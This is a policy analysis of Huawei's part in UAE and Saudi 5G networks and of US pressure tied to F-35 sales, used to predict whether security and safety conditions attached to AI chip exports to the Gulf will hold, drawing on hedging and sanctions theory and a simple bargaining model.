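# Huawei in Gulf telecom networks and what it predicts about conditions on AI compute

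## The question and the background it needs

The Chinese company Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of mobile network equipment, supplies part of the 5G networks of both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Since about 2019, the United States has pressed the two states to keep Huawei out or limit its role. US officials first tied that demand to the sale of F-35 fighter jets. Later, when the two states wanted chips for artificial intelligence, US officials made similar demands about Chinese partners. Both Gulf governments want good relations with Washington and Beijing. Scholars of international relations call this hedging, in which a smaller state keeps useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either.

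In each of these bargains, a supplier offers something valuable on the condition that the buyer limits its ties with the supplier's rival or uses the technology safely. It is too early to observe whether conditions on AI chips will last for years, but the Gulf states have faced similar offers before, and their past responses are evidence of how they will act now.

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the reasoning behind such offers. The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would put up with US procedures to get the best chips, because China could not supply a comparable package at scale. Emirati officials told CSIS that the US lead was the key reason they were willing to separate from China in AI. The theory therefore depends on the buyer's outside option, meaning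 what it can get elsewhere if it refuses. CSIS warned that if the US lead disappeared, the UAE might turn to Chinese firms, as it had in 5G.

### Huawei, 5G and the F-35

A 5G network has a radio part, a core and management software. The radio part consists of antennas and base stations on masts and rooftops, which exchange signals with phones. The core is software that runs on servers in a few buildings. It verifies each subscriber's identity, keeps track of each phone and routes calls and data. Engineers use the management software to configure and update everything else, often with the manufacturer's staff connecting remotely. An operator can buy these parts from different companies, so it matters whether a promise to "keep Huawei out" covers only the core, only the masts near certain sites, or the whole network.

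US officials argue that the Chinese Communist Party controls Huawei and could order it to help with spying or sabotage. Huawei denies that it spies for Beijing. If the officials are right, Huawei could learn who calls whom and from where if it supplied the network's core, and could cut coverage or collect nearby signals if it supplied the masts. Inspecting the equipment on delivery would not rule out these risks, because the manufacturer keeps writing the software updates.

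The F-35 is a stealth fighter, and much of its value depends on what opponents do not know about it, such as how it looks on radar, what signals it gives off, and how crews fly and maintain it. After President Trump announced that he would sell the jet to Saudi Arabia, three Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross (2025), wrote to the Secretaries of Defense and State. They feared that Beijing could reach F-35 data through Chinese cloud and telecom services in the kingdom. They noted that Huawei had opened a cloud facility in Riyadh in 2023 that supported government services, and that China Telecom had launched a project in 2024 to deliver 5G, cloud and AI services to Saudi government institutions. They asked how far the Saudi defence ministry used these services, but did not allege a leak. Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access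 F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026) reports Pentagon assessments that made a similar connection between Chinese telecom equipment in the kingdom and the jet. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes the UAE's exclusion from the F-35 to fear of Chinese espionage through Huawei's 5G equipment there.

### AI chips and export licences

AI developers rely on specialised chips that perform a great many calculations at once. They need these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge quantity of data, and then to run the finished model for users. The industry calls the chips and the data centres that house them compute. In late 2024, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, told CSIS that G42 and a subsidiary were building three data centres for Microsoft in the UAE. Together the centres would draw 160 megawatts and house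 the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The Gulf states want compute mainly because they expect to need income other than oil. Emirati strategists told CSIS that they aim for AI to supply 20 per cent of the UAE's non-oil economy by 2031. The UAE also has plentiful energy and builds quickly, which attracts US firms short of electricity at home. A foreign official told CSIS that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in AI that can match people at almost any task. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the United States wants its partnerships with the two states, besides selling chips, to keep Gulf infrastructure on US rather than Chinese technology, draw Gulf money into US-led AI, and possibly give it a say in emerging international rules for AI.

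An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item to a named buyer. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security classifies chips by performance and sorts countries into groups, and the combination determines whether an exporter needs a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in a group with Saudi Arabia that Commerce keeps for concerns about missile technology. One Emirati official complained to CSIS of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". An exporter that needs a licence names the buyer and the users in its application. Commerce consults other departments, then refuses the licence or grants it with conditions. CSIS saw G42's list of conditions, which included inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring, limits on dealing with blacklisted parties and a duty to report breaches.

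Commerce can also create exceptions that let exporters ship without applying for a license. It did so for the UAE government and a list of approved entities in July 2026, in the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs cautioned in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the rule does not end licensing, because Commerce must still approve each recipient by name.

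Chips, unlike jets, can be diverted without being moved, which makes them a particular difficulty for licences. Officials call it diversion when controlled goods, or the use of them, pass to a party not allowed to have them. A company in China can rent time over a network on a chip that stays in its rack in Abu Dhabi, which officials call remote access. Commerce has begun to write conditions against it. A January 2026 rule on chips for China, also in the Federal Register, requires applicants to show that the buyer will screen its customers, and to list remote users in China and six other countries. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with data centres anywhere that serve Chinese firms on a large scale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that rule.

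### The parties

Gulf governments have close ties to the companies involved. The main mobile operators are e& (formerly Etisalat) and du in the UAE, and stc, Mobily and Zain in Saudi Arabia. The state controls e& and stc, so US pressure on a ministry can affect the firm that signs with Huawei. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, which has a cloud subsidiary called Core42. He also heads MGX, an AI investment vehicle created in March 2024 by a state AI council, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and G42. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, a state-backed AI company founded in 2025.

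The telecom and AI businesses overlap. CSIS recorded that e&, a Huawei customer, owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the company developing Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and that G42 owned the rest. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it is a possible alternative supplier as well as the firm that US officials want removed from telecom networks.

The U.S. Commerce Department controls chip exports, and the State Department approves arms sales. The Defense Department supplies intelligence assessments, and its Defense Security Cooperation Agency notifies Congress of arms sales, as in *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), a routine notice about support for F-15 jets. Congress then has 30 days to review the sale. It can try to block the sale by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, as Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves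 $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) explained. Chip rules don't face a comparable congressional review. Commerce issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, under an exemption in the export control statute.

### When a condition holds

A condition can have little effect even after a government announces it and a buyer agrees to it. In this report, a condition holds only if it passes four tests, which each later section applies to its own cases.

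The buyer has to accept the condition, and in December 2021 the UAE did not. It suspended talks on buying the F-35, and its officials cited, among other things, US insistence on limits to its dealings with Huawei, according to The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021).

The buyer also has to carry out what it agreed to. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the removal. These accounts are much stronger evidence of compliance than a signed pledge would have been.

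Outsiders must be able to check whether the chip conditions are being met. The US Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE for this kind of purpose. But checking is harder when the same person oversees a company and leads it. Sheikh Tahnoun is responsible for the UAE's national security and chairs the company that must meet the conditions.

Finally, the supplier has to keep enforcing the condition even when doing so hurts its own interests. That depends on Washington rather than the Gulf. The United States did this with Turkey, a NATO ally that it removed from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences, at a reported cost to itself of half a billion dollars. Krishnamoorthi and colleagues cited that decision as the precedent for Saudi Arabia. If a supplier waives its terms whenever an investment or a war makes them awkward, the buyer learns not to take them seriously.

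The purpose of a condition also matters. A security condition is meant to keep technology from a rival, for instance by requiring the removal of Huawei equipment or barring Chinese users. A safety condition concerns how people build or use AI, for instance by requiring them to test models before release, report incidents or limit the size of training runs. Official language tends not to separate the two. The AI Diffusion Rule was a worldwide licensing system that Commerce issued in January 2025 and never put into effect. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule as offering chips to destinations that would accept "safety and security mitigations". Microsoft's agreement with G42 reportedly contained both kinds of condition. It barred G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance,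 which is a limit on use, and it required Microsoft's permission before G42 shared the technology with other governments.

The conditions in the Huawei record concern security, so they are fairly direct evidence about security conditions on AI compute but only indirect evidence about safety conditions. Security conditions are easier to check, because an inspector can count antennas or look for a brand name in a server hall, while a skipped safety test leaves no physical trace. The US government also has a more obvious motive to police Chinese access than to police how carefully an Emirati company trains a model.

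### Main events, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The United States removes Turkey from the F-35 programme | Krishnamoorthi and colleagues |
| January 2021 | The United States and the UAE reach a deal on 50 F-35s | The Soufan Center |
| December 2021 | The UAE suspends the F-35 talks | The Soufan Center |
| October 2022 | Commerce begins its controls on advanced chips for China | Morrison Foerster |
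| November 2023 | G42, by its own account, sells its stakes in Chinese technology firms | CSIS |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 | CSIS |
| May 2025 | The United States and the UAE sign an AI cooperation framework | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2025 | President Trump announces F-35 sales to Saudi Arabia | Al-Monitor |
| 10 July 2026 | Commerce lifts chip licensing for the UAE government and approved entities | Federal Register |
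| 17 September 2026 | The State Department approves 48 F-35s for Saudi Arabia | Al-Monitor |
| 19 November 2026 | Commerce restricts chips for data centres serving Chinese firms remotely | Morrison Foerster |

### What two countries can and cannot prove

The table covers two buyers and a handful of bargains, which is too few to estimate how often conditions hold. Even if the bargains were independent and conditions had held in three out of five, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. In fact they are not independent, because the same supplier made all the offers, the two buyers are neighbouring oil monarchies that watch each other's terms, and an Emirati minister has said that other countries are trying to learn from how the UAE balances the two powers.

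Single bargains are also hard to interpret because each involved several issues. The F-35 talks with the UAE concerned both Huawei and Israel's military advantage over its neighbours, which US law protects. The Soufan Center reported that many experts traced the breakdown to wider Emirati doubts about US commitment to the Gulf. The UAE's order for 80 French Rafale jets that same month may have been partly a way to gain leverage. The evidence doesn't support the simple conclusion that the UAE lost the jet because it refused to drop Huawei.

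Even a few cases can be informative. One clear refusal shows that the UAE will not accept every condition for a technology it badly wants, and one clear case of removal shows that an Emirati company will sometimes give up Chinese equipment. Comparisons help more when most circumstances stay the same. In 2021 the UAE balked at limits on Huawei in its national network, and two years later G42 agreed to break with Chinese suppliers. The Emirati leaders and the US administration were the same both times, so neither can easily explain the change. The differences were the technology on offer, the two years in between, and the size of the sacrifice, since clearing one company's data centres is a smaller job than rebuilding a country's phone network. The record cannot fully separate these explanations, but it can make some more plausible than others.

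Governments and companies keep most of the terms secret, and much of what is public comes from people with a stake in the answer. The CSIS researchers disclosed that they arranged some of their meetings through the UAE's embassy and heard about G42's compliance largely from G42 and Microsoft. Disputes also get more coverage than agreement. A condition that an operator accepted in 2020 and has kept since may have left no public trace, so the two states could look more resistant than they are. Undetected breaches would have the opposite effect.

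## What theories of hedging and bargaining predict

Several political science theories could explain why the UAE resisted limits on Huawei but G42 later gave up its Chinese suppliers. Some emphasise how secure a small state feels, others how friendly it is with the country pressing it, and others who controls the technology. Most of this research is on other regions, so applying it to the Gulf takes some inference.

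### Why smaller states avoid choosing

Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, gives one of the fullest accounts of hedging. His *Explaining Hedging* (2024) treats it as a form of insurance, in which a state keeps fallback options in case a partner lets it down. The state deliberately adopts some policies that work against each other. Malaysia, for example, has close military ties with the United States but has also built up defence cooperation with China since the 2010s, despite its worries about Chinese conduct in the South China Sea.

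In Kuik's theory, a state's choice depends on whether it is sure that it faces an immediate, dominant threat and whether it is sure of a reliable protector. A state that is sure of both joins its protector against the threat, which scholars call balancing. A state with a clear threat and no reliable protector gives in to a stronger power for safety, and a state with a reliable protector and no serious threat follows the protector for profit. Kuik calls both bandwagoning. States hedge when they are sure of neither the threat nor the protector. Malaysia relied on an alliance with Britain until British leaders decided in 1968 to withdraw from "east of Suez", and it has avoided alliances since the early 1970s.

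The Gulf fits this theory only in part. Gulf rulers do doubt US protection. Dannreuther (2023), in *Saudi Arabia and the UAE*, traces their doubts to Washington's failure to support the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak in 2011, its decision not to strike Syria in 2013 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But they see Iran as the main threat, while Washington wants them to avoid China. In March 2026, according to IndraStra's *Hedging in Tatters* (2026), the UAE withdrew its ambassador from Tehran and noted that Iran had launched more attacks on Emirati territory than on Israel. Such attacks should make Emirati leaders surer of the threat. If they also trusted US protection, Kuik's theory would predict that they side firmly with Washington against Iran, but not necessarily against China, which buys their oil and has not attacked them.

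Kuik also argues that a small state wants security, prosperity and autonomy, and that no single policy can deliver all three. How its rulers justify their power at home largely determines what it gives up. Rulers who rely on economic results tend to put prosperity first and play down long-term security risks. Those who rely on national or religious identity guard their autonomy more closely, even at a material loss. Gulf monarchies rely on both, so they might accept conditions on AI chips, which could bring growth, and still resent foreign instructions about their phone networks. This part of the theory is weak because it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. The theory predicts more firmly that Gulf rulers will reject a general demand to choose sides but may accept narrower demands.

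Scholars of the Gulf mostly agree that Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend on different powers for different things. Dannreuther finds that the two states mix balancing, bandwagoning and hedging. They have no credible alternative to the United States for defence against Iran, and in return for its protection they make large arms purchases and give it access to bases. Trade has shifted towards Asia, whose share of Gulf exports rose from 32 per cent in 1980 to 51 per cent in 2019, with China the most important Asian buyer. The analyst Eleonora Ardemagni says in Alhurra's *Why the Gulf Is Getting Friendly with China* that Gulf ties with China and others "reinforce, rather than replace" US security guarantees. On this view, US demands should carry most weight when Gulf leaders think their defence is at stake.

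Researchers disagree about how long the UAE can keep hedging between China and the United States. Samaan (2022), in *The United Arab Emirates and Sino-American Competition*, quotes the Emirati scholar Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, who said in 2021 that the trend was towards more China and less America and that "there is nothing America can do about this". Samaan doubts that. Emirati leaders admire Singapore, which trades heavily with China and cooperates closely with the US military, but he thinks they misread its example. Singapore avoids provoking Washington on security. It chose the Swedish company Ericsson for 5G and limits its defence relations with Beijing to occasional courtesy visits. If Samaan is right, the UAE will eventually have to give way on sensitive technology, because its security depends on the United States.

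### When pressure on a partner works

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner asks why economic pressure works on some countries and not on others, and he opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost it roughly half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein gave up no Kuwaiti territory in response. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close partner, to press it to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the US terms.

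Drezner explains the difference by what each government expected to happen next. A government under pressure weighs the immediate loss of trade or aid and also considers how a concession would affect later disputes. An enemy can use the concession as leverage and will take it as a sign of weakness, so a government that faces an enemy may hold out even when its losses are large. With a friend it expects fewer disputes, so the immediate loss matters more. The resulting paradox, which gives the book its title, is that governments are keenest to sanction their enemies, who concede least. They threaten a friend only when they would lose little and the friend would lose a lot, and the friend then concedes a great deal.

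For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both US partners, the theory predicts large concessions over any technology that they need much more than Washington needs the sale. That prediction could fail if Emirati leaders expected that dropping Huawei would only lead to demands about ports and drones, because they would then see the first concession as a loss in itself. Kuik thinks a small state loses some autonomy by relying on even a friendly protector, while Drezner thinks friendship reduces what a state loses by conceding.

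The general evidence on sanctions is mixed. Drezner cites a database of 116 cases, compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, in which more than 35 per cent succeeded even by a strict standard. The political scientist Robert Pape argues that they coded many of those cases wrongly. Israel is also an imperfect guide to the Gulf, because no Saudi or Emirati electorate can remove a ruler who refuses.

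Heavy losses do not guarantee concessions either. In *How not to sanction*, Drezner finds that the sanctions on Iraq and those that the Trump administration reimposed on Iran in 2018 did crippling damage without any observable concession. In slides for MIT Seminar XXI, a course for US national security officials, he says pressure is more likely to succeed when the demand is well defined, the costs fall on the ruling elite, and no outside power, or "black knight", makes up the loss. China is the obvious candidate for black knight if a Gulf state loses access to US technology.

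Successful pressure may also leave little trace. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before they begin. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the public record of the Gulf bargains probably omits some of them.

### Who controls the network

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) put less weight on friendship and more on the shape of economic networks. They argue that businesses tend to route their dealings through a few central hubs because everyone gains from using the system that others already use. Banks around the world, for example, send payment instructions through one messaging service, SWIFT. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it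 (the "chokepoint effect").

A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that can use it. With SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off. On the internet, US agencies collected vast amounts of information from American companies but lacked the legal means to make those companies cut off other countries. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has so many sellers that no state can easily shut a buyer out.

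Their argument predicts that the same Gulf buyer will respond differently depending on the product. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the Commerce Department can withhold them through its licensing system. In 5G equipment, Huawei's main Western rivals are Swedish and Finnish, so Washington has no comparable control over the equipment it wants Gulf operators to buy instead.

Farrell and Newman also expect this power to weaken with use. When Washington cut the Chinese telecom company ZTE off from US suppliers, Chinese leaders put more effort into making their own chips. Users stay in a network only as long as leaving would be worse than staying. A condition that holds today could therefore fail later because earlier conditions gave the buyer or China a reason to build a substitute.

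### A simple model

Two inequalities bring much of this together, one for the buyer's decision to accept a condition and one for its decision to keep to it. A buyer accepts if

V − c ≥ O

where V is the value of the good to the buyer, c is the cost of meeting the condition, and O is the value of the buyer's outside option. For a Gulf state, c includes replacing Chinese equipment and losing Chinese business. That business is large. Samaan reports that about 60 per cent of Chinese exports to Europe and Africa pass through Dubai's Jebel Ali port and that more than 6,000 Chinese companies have registered in the UAE.

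The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Invented case | V | c | O | V − c | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful good, decent substitute | 50 | 30 | 35 | 20 | Refuses |
| Very valuable good, poor substitute | 100 | 30 | 40 | 70 | Accepts |
| Very valuable good, good substitute | 100 | 30 | 80 | 70 | Refuses |

The last row shows that the value of a good does not by itself determine how much its supplier can ask for. The limit is V − O, the gap between the product and the next best one, which is 15 in the first case, 60 in the second and 20 in the third. When the UAE considered the F-35, its outside option was the French Rafale, and for AI chips it would probably be Huawei's. A rich buyer can afford more alternatives, and the UAE's economy reached $569.1 billion in 2025, according to the Belfer Center's *The UAE Transforming into a Middle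 Power Through Effective Strategies* (2026).

But China's offer comes with conditions. ORF Middle East's *The Gulf's Critical Minerals Balancing Act* describes how China tightened its export controls on critical minerals in April and October 2025 and added restrictions on how buyers may use them. If China attached similar terms to its chips, O would fall.

The theories describe changes to different terms of the inequality. Farrell and Newman's hubs lower O, because a buyer shut out of a hub has few other places to go. The fear of future demands that Drezner describes raises c. In the second case the buyer is 30 better off accepting, so it would refuse if it expected further demands to cost it more than 30. The doubts about the protector that Kuik describes lower V. Suppose that the buyer must meet the condition first and thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the supplier will then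 deliver. The good is now worth 60 to it on average, which leaves 30 after the cost of the condition, less than the 40 it would get from its outside option.

After delivery, the buyer complies if

d × r × L ≥ g

where d is the chance that someone detects a breach, r is the chance that the supplier then punishes it, L is the buyer's loss from punishment, and g is its gain from the breach. These numbers are invented too.

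| Invented case | d | r | L | g | d × r × L | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair inspection, reluctant supplier | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 6 | Breaches |
| Fair inspection, firmer supplier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 15 | Complies |
| Perfect inspection, very reluctant supplier | 1.0 | 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 6 | Breaches |

Because the three factors multiply, inspectors cannot make up for a supplier that will not act on what they find. With d at 0.5, the buyer complies only if it puts the chance of punishment at one in three or higher. The evidence from the UAE isn't encouraging. In *How the UAE keeps the US close while hedging against it*, US and Arab officials told Middle East Eye that the UAE was facing few consequences for sensitive projects linked to China.

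A heavier penalty may not help much, because raising L can lower r. The supplier has usually invested more in deals that are worth more to the buyer. If a breach harms the supplier by 20 and cancelling the deal would harm it by 40, it will punish the buyer only if it gains at least another 20 by deterring other buyers. A buyer that can work this out will expect many breaches to go unpunished. L is also smaller if the supplier delivers everything at once, since it can then withhold only repairs, updates and future orders.

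Weak enforcement can even make a buyer more willing to sign. The buyer that refused in the first table, with V at 50 and O at 35, would value the deal at 44 and accept if it could quietly evade the whole condition at an expected penalty of 6. A buyer that readily agrees to demanding terms may therefore not expect anyone to enforce them.

### Predictions

The model gives three predictions.

1. Conditions fail when a good substitute exists. The buyer refuses them outright or bargains them down. A Gulf state that accepted costly terms while it had a nearly equal alternative would be evidence against this.
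2. Conditions fail when breaches are hard to see. A ban on Chinese hardware in a server hall should hold better than a ban on Chinese customers who rent time over a network. This one is hard to test, because hidden breaches leave no record. The best evidence will come from cases in which outsiders gained access and reported what they found.
3. Conditions fail when the supplier wants the deal as much as the buyer does. Waivers, softer terms and unpunished breaches should become more common as US companies and officials come to depend on Gulf money, electricity or military help. A penalty that clearly hurt the United States, like Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme, would count against this.

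The theories also disagree in ways the record can test. If control of hubs matters most, a government should concede more on AI chips than it does on phone networks at about the same time. If friendship matters most, as Drezner argues, Washington's closest partners should have dropped Huawei more readily than other countries that faced similar costs. If Kuik is right, Gulf governments should limit any concession to a particular company or sector and keep expanding their other dealings with China.

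### What the model leaves out

The model treats a country as one person weighing gains and losses. *A political theory of economic statecraft* uses the term "commercial liberals" for scholars who expect compliance to rise with the economic value at stake, and the model largely shares their expectation. Several things that matter to Gulf rulers do not fit the model well.

Prestige is one factor. A stealth fighter or a giant data centre brings status as well as military or economic benefits, so a public condition on it can be humiliating. A ruler may find the same demand much easier to accept in private. In November 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the Biden administration had demanded a halt to work on a suspected Chinese military site at Abu Dhabi's port. Samaan says Emirati officials would not comment but were furious, and that leaks to the American press fed the mistrust between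 the two governments.

Sovereignty is a similar problem, since a government may object to a foreign veto even if it does little practical harm. The Fiker Institute (2026), a Dubai think tank, describes Gulf hedging as a response to an "autonomy–interoperability dilemma". Armed forces that want to work with American ones need compatible equipment, and relying on that equipment gives Washington influence over what else they buy. If a government rejected a condition that would do it little harm, on a good it could not get elsewhere, that would be one sign that sovereignty was the obstacle.

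A condition also hurts some parts of a country more than others. Dubai lacks Abu Dhabi's oil wealth and depends on its port and on foreign companies, so a quarrel with China would probably hurt it more, though Abu Dhabi's leaders make most of the decisions about chips and jets. Pressure on G42 reaches the ruling family directly because Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it, and Drezner's work suggests that this works better than pressure on the public. But the pressure could also make the family less willing to let inspectors in.

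Relations between rulers can change the terms from one year to the next. Dannreuther recalls that after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Western leaders shunned Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, while Vladimir Putin greeted him warmly in public. A Saudi ruler who remembers that may value keeping other partners more than trade figures would justify. A friendly US president can also lower the chance of punishment even if the written conditions stay the same.

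## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia bought from Huawei and what they limited

Most of the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's early 5G contracts date from 2019, when the US campaign against Huawei was only starting to reach the Gulf. Their operators signed with Huawei before Washington offered them much in return for avoiding the company.

A government under this kind of pressure can adopt, limit or refuse Huawei. It adopts Huawei if the country's operators use the equipment in public networks without special restrictions. It limits Huawei if it splits contracts among suppliers or keeps the company out of sensitive parts of the network, such as the core or military sites. It refuses Huawei if it keeps the company out of 5G altogether. Limits are the hardest to identify because phone companies everywhere like to have two or three suppliers to bargain with, so a split contract may have nothing to do with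 security.

Most of the detail comes from company announcements. Suppliers seldom publicise the work they lose, and they use "end-to-end" so loosely that two rivals can each claim to have built the same operator's network.

### Etisalat and du

Etisalat opened a commercial 5G network in May 2018. In February 2019 it announced a deal for Huawei to supply radio equipment, the core, and the transport network that carries traffic between them, according to Saudi Gazette's *Etisalat partners with Huawei to deploy 5G network* (2019). A day later Ericsson (2019) announced that Etisalat had also chosen it to deploy a 5G radio network. Nokia supplied radio equipment too, but of these deals only Huawei's included the core.

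The operator, now called e&, has since expanded Huawei's role. In August 2025 it reported putting a new Huawei radio unit into its live network (e&, 2025). That October it agreed to add Huawei software to the core of its 5G-Advanced network, an upgraded form of 5G. According to Zawya's *e& brings AI to the heart of 5G-Advanced with Huawei*, the main addition collects and analyses large amounts of live network data to predict faults and allocate capacity. Software that reads live data inside the core is much closer to what US officials fear than a rooftop antenna is. e& promised that the new features would be opt-in, with privacy and consent controls. It did not explain who would maintain the software or from where, which matters more to those officials than customer consent.

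In April 2026 e& and Huawei finished a trial of network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones with their own performance guarantees, according to Mid-East.Info's *e& and Huawei redefine 5G-Advanced with intelligent dynamic network slicing* (2026). Two months later e& (2026) awarded a contract for radio equipment in a new frequency band and identified the winner only as a "strategic infrastructure partner", though it had named Huawei freely before. e& may have become more careful about publicity, or the winner may be another company that didn't want to be named.

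du, the second Emirati operator, was also working with Huawei by October 2019. In March 2021 it signed a four-year deal with Nokia (2021) for radio equipment at new sites, and the law firm CMS's *5G regulation and law in UAE* lists both companies as du's partners.

du has relied heavily on Huawei for 5G-Advanced. The two companies signed a memorandum in February 2024 (Capacity, *Huawei, du sign MoU to build out 5G-advanced in the Middle East*) and launched the technology on du's live network in August 2025 (Al Bawaba, *du achieves major 5G-Advanced milestone, strengthening UAE's network leadership*, 2025). In December 2025 they made a three-year agreement on microwave links, which carry a mast's traffic by radio where fibre is scarce. An early link is in Al Warqa, a district of Dubai, according to Huawei's *du first global integration of 25Gbps E-band Backhaul into 5G-A* (2025). A memorandum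 in March 2026 covered very fast coverage in shopping centres, hotels and airports (Al Bawaba, *du and Huawei partner to deliver 10gbps network experience through 5G-A technology*, 2026). The live launch and the three-year agreement are firmer evidence than the memoranda, which do not oblige anyone to buy.

### stc, Zain and Mobily

In February 2019, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's state visit to China, Huawei vice-president Mark Xue told an investment forum that Saudi Arabia would begin deploying the company's 5G equipment over the next year. Caixin Global's *Huawei to Build Saudi Arabia's 5G Infrastructure* (2019) described this as rare good news for Huawei after months of defending itself against security accusations.

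Saudi Arabia's largest operator, stc, spread the work more evenly than Xue's remark suggested. Huawei had helped it build the country's first complete 5G network in 2018, including the core, according to TelecomLead's *STC selects Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia for 5G network*. In February 2019 stc announced deals with three suppliers within days of each other. Nokia would start in the west and south, including Makkah and Madinah, and expected to finish by the end of 2020 (Nokia, 2019). Ericsson would provide radio equipment, a core and transport (Ericsson, 2019). Under its contract, the "Aspiration Project", Huawei would modernise the wireless network and build 5G, according to Eye of Riyadh's *STC and Huawei Announce the "5G Aspiration Project"* (2019).

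A month later, according to Converge Digest's *STC builds multivendor 5G with Huawei, Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia* (2019), stc announced it had verified that core equipment from Huawei and the American company Cisco worked with radio equipment from Ericsson and Nokia. An operator worried about Chinese spying would more likely have used Huawei for radio equipment and kept it out of the core, so stc's choice looks like ordinary commercial practice.

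The division may also be geographic. Pipeline's *stc and Ericsson to Expand Saudi 5G* reports that stc agreed in 2026 to add sites and capacity "across Ericsson's footprint in Saudi Arabia", which suggests that each supplier has its own territory. If so, removing Huawei would mean rebuilding whole areas, and the disruption would be concentrated in particular cities.

Ericsson has gained the most from stc's recent announcements. In December 2025 it signed a five-year agreement with stc covering core and radio, and Computer Weekly reported that Ericsson's radio equipment would be central to stc's expansion. This looks more like a move away from Huawei than any other deal in either country. But Converge Digest's *Ericsson wins 5 year contract with stc* notes that Ericsson will also integrate other companies' products, so stc evidently expects to keep more than one supplier.

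Zain evidently used both Nokia and Huawei for its Saudi 5G network, so an "end-to-end" deal with one vendor did not exclude the other. In June 2019, Nokia (2019) announced a three-year deal to deploy thousands of Zain 5G sites with its end-to-end portfolio. That October, Huawei (2019) announced that Zain had launched 5G across the country on a "Huawei-powered" network. In February 2022, Nokia (2022) won further work covering every region of the kingdom. Huawei also remained a supplier. GSMA's *Zain KSA deploys 600MHz NR network* (2026), a case study from the mobile industry's trade body, describes software that Zain and Huawei developed together for a new low-frequency network.

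Comparable evidence on Mobily is lacking, so the Saudi findings rest on stc and Zain.

### The US campaign reaches the Gulf

In autumn 2019 Ajit Pai, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Robert Strayer, a State Department communications policy official, visited Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain. All three countries used Huawei equipment. Strayer told reporters that any government that judged suppliers on security would exclude Huawei from 5G, The Express Tribune reported. The US had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with countries that used the company's equipment.

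That threat was hard to believe in the Gulf. Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, the UAE hosted American soldiers, and Washington was planning to station troops in Saudi Arabia. Withholding intelligence from those governments would probably have made American forces less safe too.

In 2020 the Trump administration turned its warnings into a programme, the Clean Network, which the Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes as a digital trade zone that excludes Chinese companies. China responded with a rival Global Data Security Initiative. Keith Krach, an under secretary of state, toured 16 countries in the Middle East and Europe that autumn to promote the American programme, according to The National's *US official focuses on 5G opportunities during Middle East visit*. Etisalat had made its agreement with Huawei about 20 months earlier. Joining the Clean Network would have meant replacing new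 equipment, and US officials had not yet offered a reward for complying, as they later did with the F-35.

### What the operators and officials answered

du replied that it had looked for security flaws and found none. Its chief technology officer, Saleem Albalooshi, told Reuters in October 2019 that du had its own laboratories, that its staff visited Huawei's, and that they had not seen "any evidence that there are security holes specifically in 5G". His answer was reasonable for an engineer but did not meet the US objection, which was about later software updates and orders from Beijing as much as existing flaws.

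He was more worried about intelligence sharing. He called the threat "definitely a concern" but said it was a matter for the government and that the regulator governed du, according to Reuters' *UAE telecom du sees no evidence of 'security holes'*. Two months later the regulator opened a joint 5G laboratory with Huawei in Dubai.

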